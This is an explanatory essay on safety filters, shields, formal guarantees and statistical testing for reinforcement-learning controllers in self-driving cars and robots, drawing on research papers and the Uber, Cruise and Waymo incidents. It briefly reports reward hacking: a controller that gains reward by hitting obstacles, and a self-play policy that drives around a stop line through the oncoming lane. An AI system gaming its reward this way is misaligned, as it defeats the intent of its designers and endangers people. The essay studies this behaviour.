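Traffic rules can be very specific. Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing, even if no child is in sight. A filter that only prevents collisions would let a car drive past. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 of its driverless taxis because they could pass stopped school buses illegally. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported 19 such cases, and it reported more after a software update. The recall shows that a company with years of experience on public roads could still mishandle a well-known written rule. Waymo uses trained networks extensively, but the recall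 concerned what the cars did on the road, so it is not evidence against any particular training method, including reinforcement learning.

### Too many states to check

A shield calculated in advance has to classify every state in its model. If an engineer divides each variable into ten cells, six variables give a million states, which a laptop can handle. Twenty variables give 10²⁰ states, and a computer that visits a billion states per second would need about 3,200 years to visit them all.

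Twenty variables are only enough to describe a car and four other road users, because each needs two numbers for position, one for speed and one for direction. Ten cells per variable is also very coarse. On a 100-metre stretch of road, each cell is 10 metres long, so a pedestrian in front of the car can fall in the same cell as one beside it. With 100 cells per variable, the number of states rises to 10⁴⁰.

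Engineers can shrink the model by leaving out variables that do not affect safety, such as a drone's destination. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, current methods can handle billions of states, or about nine variables with ten cells each, but real applications may need far more. Leaving out a variable also adds the assumption that it does not affect safety. If engineers leave out the weight of the drone's package and a heavy package makes the drone slower to turn, the shield will permit turns that crash the drone into a wall.

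Another way to reduce the work is to check only the current situation. Krasowski points out that to verify a trained driving policy in advance, engineers would have to work out every traffic situation that could occur, and repeat the verification whenever the policy changed. A filter that runs while the car is driving checks only the actions available at that moment, as the braking rule did. But the computer has to finish each check before the next decision, and the model still has to be accurate. Krasowski notes that engineers often have a good model of their own vehicle, or can estimate one from recorded trips, but that other traffic is much harder to model because nobody knows where it will go next.

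### Learning the model from experience

If nobody can write the model by hand, a network can learn one. He, León and Belardinelli (2021), in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, call their version latent shielding. It works as follows:

1. The controller acts in its environment, and the algorithm records what it observes and whether a violation occurs.
2. A network learns to compress each observation into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and to predict the next latent state after each action. Another network learns to predict which latent states are violations.
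3. Before each action, the shield uses these networks to simulate several possible futures, up to 20 in the experiments.
4. If the share of futures with a violation is above a threshold, the shield tries other actions until it finds one that passes. If none passes, it takes a random action.

With 20 futures and a threshold of 15%, the shield intervenes only when at least four futures contain a violation. It looks ahead a fixed number of steps, two in one test environment and six in the other, so it can miss a danger that is already unavoidable but beyond that range.

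He et al. compared latent shielding with no shield and with an earlier method that looks ahead by running the simulator's own program. In one environment, the controller saw an image of a grid with forbidden squares, and the layout was either fixed or different each time. In the other, a car had to stop as close as possible to a cliff edge, and its controls sometimes stuck. The table shows the average number of violations per test episode and, in brackets, the total during training.

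| Task | No shield | Latent shield | Shield that runs the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed layout | 2.25 (2,306) | 0.30 (1,262) | 0 (0) |
| Grid, changing layout | 33.7 (15,309) | 4.50 (14,018) | 0 (0) |
| Cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | 0 (90) | 0 (58) | 0 (24) |
| Cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | 0.54 (158) | 0.18 (92) | 0.22 (80) |

On the grids, the latent shield cut violations in testing to about a seventh, and the controller earned more reward than with either alternative. The shield helped much less during training, and total violations fell by only 8% with changing layouts. The shield that ran the simulator prevented every violation on the grids, but engineers have no such simulator for a real street.

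According to He and colleagues, latent shielding loses the formal guarantee because its predictions are only as good as the learned model. The controller also has to visit unsafe states during training so that the networks have examples of violations. Training on the grid starts with the shield switched off, because an untrained shield might classify every state as unsafe and stop the controller from collecting the experience that would correct it. An engineer could avoid real damage by training the networks in a simulator first, but the simulator would have to match the real system.

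### Not knowing what is there

The braking rule uses the distance to the obstacle, but a camera supplies only an image. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) trained an object detector to locate the dangerous objects in an image before reinforcement learning began. They made its training images by pasting one picture of each object onto a background in many positions. During reinforcement learning and later use, a filter uses the detected positions to check each action against a rule that they had proved safe with a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The filter replaces any unsafe action with a random safe one.

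In their simplest example, a car may choose acceleration a if

2b(d − ε) > v² + (a + b)(aT² + 2Tv)

Here d is the measured distance to the obstacle, v the speed, b the braking strength, T the time between decisions and ε a margin for errors in perception. For the earlier car, with v = 10, b = 5 and T = 0.1, holding the speed (a = 0) makes the right-hand side 110, so d must be more than 11 + ε metres, or 11.5 metres if the margin is half a metre. A less precise detector makes the car keep a greater distance, but the proof still holds.

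Hunt and colleagues tested the method on four simple simulated tasks. Without a filter, PPO took between 3,733 and 13,983 unsafe actions per task during training. With the filter, it took none. In one task, hitting an obstacle removed it and scattered new items that earned a reward when collected, so a controller could gain reward by causing damage. The filter blocked this reward hacking. The filtered controller earned nearly twice the reward on the adaptive cruise control task and similar rewards on the other three.

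The proof assumes that the detector finds every dangerous object and that each position is wrong by no more than a known amount, ε. Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions "mild and reasonable" for most practical systems. That is plausible for simulated images in which an obstacle always looks much the same, but doubtful for a street, where the worst errors are missed objects rather than small errors of position. If the detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothing, as the delivery robot's scanner missed the glass door, no value of ε can compensate for the error.

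An Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 after this kind of failure. According to a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier movement to predict her path, so it never predicted the path correctly. It recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

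The software then delayed emergency braking for one second, while the system checked whether the hazard was real or the human operator took over. Uber's engineers had written this rule because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. At about 19 metres per second, the car covered most of the remaining distance during the delay, and it hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Uber had also switched off the car maker's own emergency braking while its software was driving.

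Developers normally use trained networks to classify objects, but the delay was a hand-written rule. The NTSB named the probable cause of the crash as the operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone, and it also criticised Uber's safety procedures. It did not attribute the crash to reinforcement learning. The crash is still relevant to learned controllers because any safety filter on the car would have received the same wrong information about the pedestrian, even if its braking rule had been proved correct.

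Sensors cannot detect some hazards, such as a person behind a corner. A filter then has to choose an action that is safe in every situation that fits what the system can see. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that problems of this kind can be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve all of them. Cautious shields exist for non-trivial examples, but they rule out some safe actions.

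### When no safe action is left

A filter has to keep the system in states from which a safe action exists, and this is harder on a road than in a water tank. If a child could run out 2 metres ahead, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² has to drive at no more than √(2 × 5 × 2), or about 4.5 m/s, to be able to stop. If a lorry approaches from behind with cars on both sides, the car may have no safe action at all. Hunt and colleagues assume that a safe action always remains. When none remains, an engineer cannot calculate a shield, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests lowering the safety requirement if possible.

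Engineers often rely on a fallback, such as pulling over and stopping, but the fallback can also be dangerous in a situation they did not foresee. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked but ran her over and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 miles per hour.

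Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the law firm's January 2024 report includes a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. According to Exponent, the software wrongly identified the collision as a side impact, so its planned response was to move the car out of traffic. The woman's legs were in view of a side camera, but the software did not classify or track them. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay in place after a similar collision.

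The pull-over response, which engineers had designed, makes sense after a minor scrape in moving traffic. It was wrong here because the software misjudged the state. Exponent did not trace the failure to reinforcement learning, but a learned controller with the same fallback could have made the same mistake. Anyone who proves that a fallback is safe from every state in some region also has to show that the system can tell whether it is in that region.

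### What other people might do

Pedestrians and drivers are the hardest part of the environment to model. The safest assumption is that they will do the worst thing they physically can. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests this assumption in a grid where one drone delivers packages and the shield assumes that another drone is trying to hit it. The shielded drone never collided, and it learned the task in a fraction of the time an unshielded drone needed.

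The same assumption can force a car to drive very slowly. Suppose a pedestrian is standing 1.5 metres from the car's path and could step out at 3 m/s, which would put her in front of the car in half a second. If the car brakes at 5 m/s², it can stop in that time only from 2.5 m/s (9 km/h) or less, so it could never go faster than that on a busy shopping street.

Engineers therefore usually prove something weaker, such as legal safety, which excuses collisions that other road users made unavoidable. For mobile robots, they may instead prove passive safety, which requires only that the robot is standing still when any collision happens. A passively safe delivery robot would stop before a running child reached it, but the child could still trip over it.

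The best-known version for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the company Mobileye proposed it in 2017 in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS turns common-sense duties into formulas: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on the right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. For the first of these, a car travelling at speed v behind another at speed w has to keep a distance of at least

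vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − w² / (2h)

The formula assumes that the car behind takes ρ seconds to react, accelerates at up to a during that time and then brakes at b or harder. It also assumes that the car in front brakes no harder than h. If both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and h = 8 m/s², the distance is

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres

If the assumptions hold, a car that keeps this distance will provably not hit the one in front. But engineers have to choose the numbers in those assumptions. If they assume that the car in front can brake at no more than 6 m/s², the required distance falls to 32 metres and the proof is just as valid. If the car in front hits a fallen tree and stops dead, a car that follows at 40.4 metres and behaves as badly as the formula allows will hit that car at about 14 m/s.

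RSS and legal safety define who is to blame for a collision, which is useful for courts and designers, but people can still be hurt in collisions that these definitions excuse. A rule based only on right of way might have excused the Uber car, because Herzberg was crossing outside a crosswalk, but the RSS duty to avoid a crash where possible would not have, since the car had over five seconds to respond. These definitions also depend on perception, because a car can keep its distance only from vehicles it has detected.

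### Why testing does not fill the gap

If a proof is out of reach, engineers can run the controller many times and count the failures. Suppose the delivery robot completes n trips without a collision. If its true collision rate is p, the probability of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so after n trips without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate p is below about 3/n. The hospital manager's limit of 0.5% therefore requires 600 trips without a collision, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires 30,000. One collision during the tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

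Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Deaths are common in total but rare per mile. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration put the US rate for 2024 at about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse, a company would need

3 / 0.000000012 = 250 million miles

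without a single death. Kalra and Paddock used the rate of 1.09 that applied when they wrote, and arrived at 275 million miles. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the rate to within 20% takes far longer, because it requires about 96 deaths, or 8 billion miles at the 2024 rate.

A large fleet can now cover such distances more quickly. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving 200 miles a day, would reach 250 million miles in about 14 months. But the result would apply only to the software and roads tested. Companies update their software far more often than once a year, and a retrained policy is a different controller. A company can argue that an update is small and most of the earlier evidence carries over, but that argument rests on engineering judgement, not on the 3/n rule.

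Testing measures common failures much better than rare ones. Human drivers in the United States average one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres, so a company could show that its cars do no worse by driving them about 2.5 million kilometres without one. Deaths are much rarer, so testing takes far longer to establish anything about them. Simulation makes billions of kilometres practical, but the failure rate in a simulator may differ from the rate on real roads.

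### What learning achieved without a proof

The best evidence that a learned controller can be very safe without hard guarantees comes from such a simulator. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving policy trained at Apple by self-play, in which a controller learns by interacting with copies of itself. The simulator, Gigaflow, put up to 150 road users on each map, all controlled by the same network. The policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors, and it trained without any human driving data.

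A simple reward encouraged each car to reach its destination, avoid collisions and stay aligned with the centre of its lane, and penalised running red lights or stop signs and accelerating or braking too sharply. Each car had different weights for these terms, so some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. The policy had access to the weights of the car it was driving but not those of the others, so it had to learn to cope with unpredictable drivers.

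Without any further training, the policy beat the best earlier results on three standard benchmarks, although specialists had designed or trained the earlier systems for each benchmark. It had learned on variations of eight artificial maps with 136 kilometres of road in total, yet it handled real street layouts and recordings with the gaps and errors of real sensors. In a long simulated test, it drove over 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents. That is more than three times the distance between police-reported crashes for human drivers, and the simulated count should include minor collisions that would go unreported.

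This result seriously challenges the view that a hand-designed reward can't produce careful driving. Training on a huge amount of varied experience achieved much of what engineers otherwise try to achieve with filters and curated data. But the test that produced the 17.5-year figure was easier than driving on a real road. The researchers reduced the random disturbances, let the cars make decisions more often, and set every car's reward weights to put safety first, so all the traffic consisted of cautious copies of the same driver.

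The results in recorded traffic are less clear. In the Waymax benchmark, which starts from recordings of real roads, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined each collision and judged that only five were avoidable and the policy's fault. They attributed the others to simulated drivers who swerved into the car or to scenes that began with a collision. Each scene covers less than 100 metres, so the policy had those five collisions in less than about 4,400 kilometres. That is at least one every 880 kilometres or so, thousands of times more often than in the long test. The comparison is unfair to the policy, because the scenes are full of merges, difficult turns and encounters with pedestrians, and other factors contributed to the five collisions. But it still shows that the failure rate depends heavily on the traffic around the car. The researchers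 say that claims about the physical world must wait until such policies have been transferred to real cars, and that their work largely leaves out perception.

Other studies find the same dependence on traffic. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained policies by self-play with a simple reward. These policies almost never caused collisions when driving among copies of themselves, but they did worse when a standard formula controlled the other cars, and more training did not close the gap. The paper credits Gigaflow's varied rewards with largely solving this problem. According to *SPACeR* (2025), self-play policies may still drive differently from people and fail to coordinate with them safely.

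In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to build a similar system for real use in Tartu, Estonia. They trained on a detailed map of the city with a reward modelled on Gigaflow's, including a penalty for crossing the stop line at a red light. On a benchmark where the Gigaflow policy scored 93 out of 100, their two models scored 29 and 30. These scores do not show that the original result was wrong, because their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and the model they studied most closely trained on 57 years of driving, compared with 9,500 for Gigaflow.

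The stop line in the simulator covered only the lane entering the intersection, and the policy learned to drive around it through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations inspected. Most of the others happened because the simulator and the benchmark defined a violation differently. At crosswalks, the policy drove in front of a walking pedestrian in 15% of the test scenes. It had received no reward for giving way, and the simulator had given it perfect information about where everyone was.

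They also staged 63 encounters in which one car approached from a main road and another from a side road with a stop line. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way, and hiding the stop line from the policy changed the outcome only once. The two copies of the policy had developed their own convention for who went first. A human driver on the main road would expect priority, and nothing in the training had taught the policy that.
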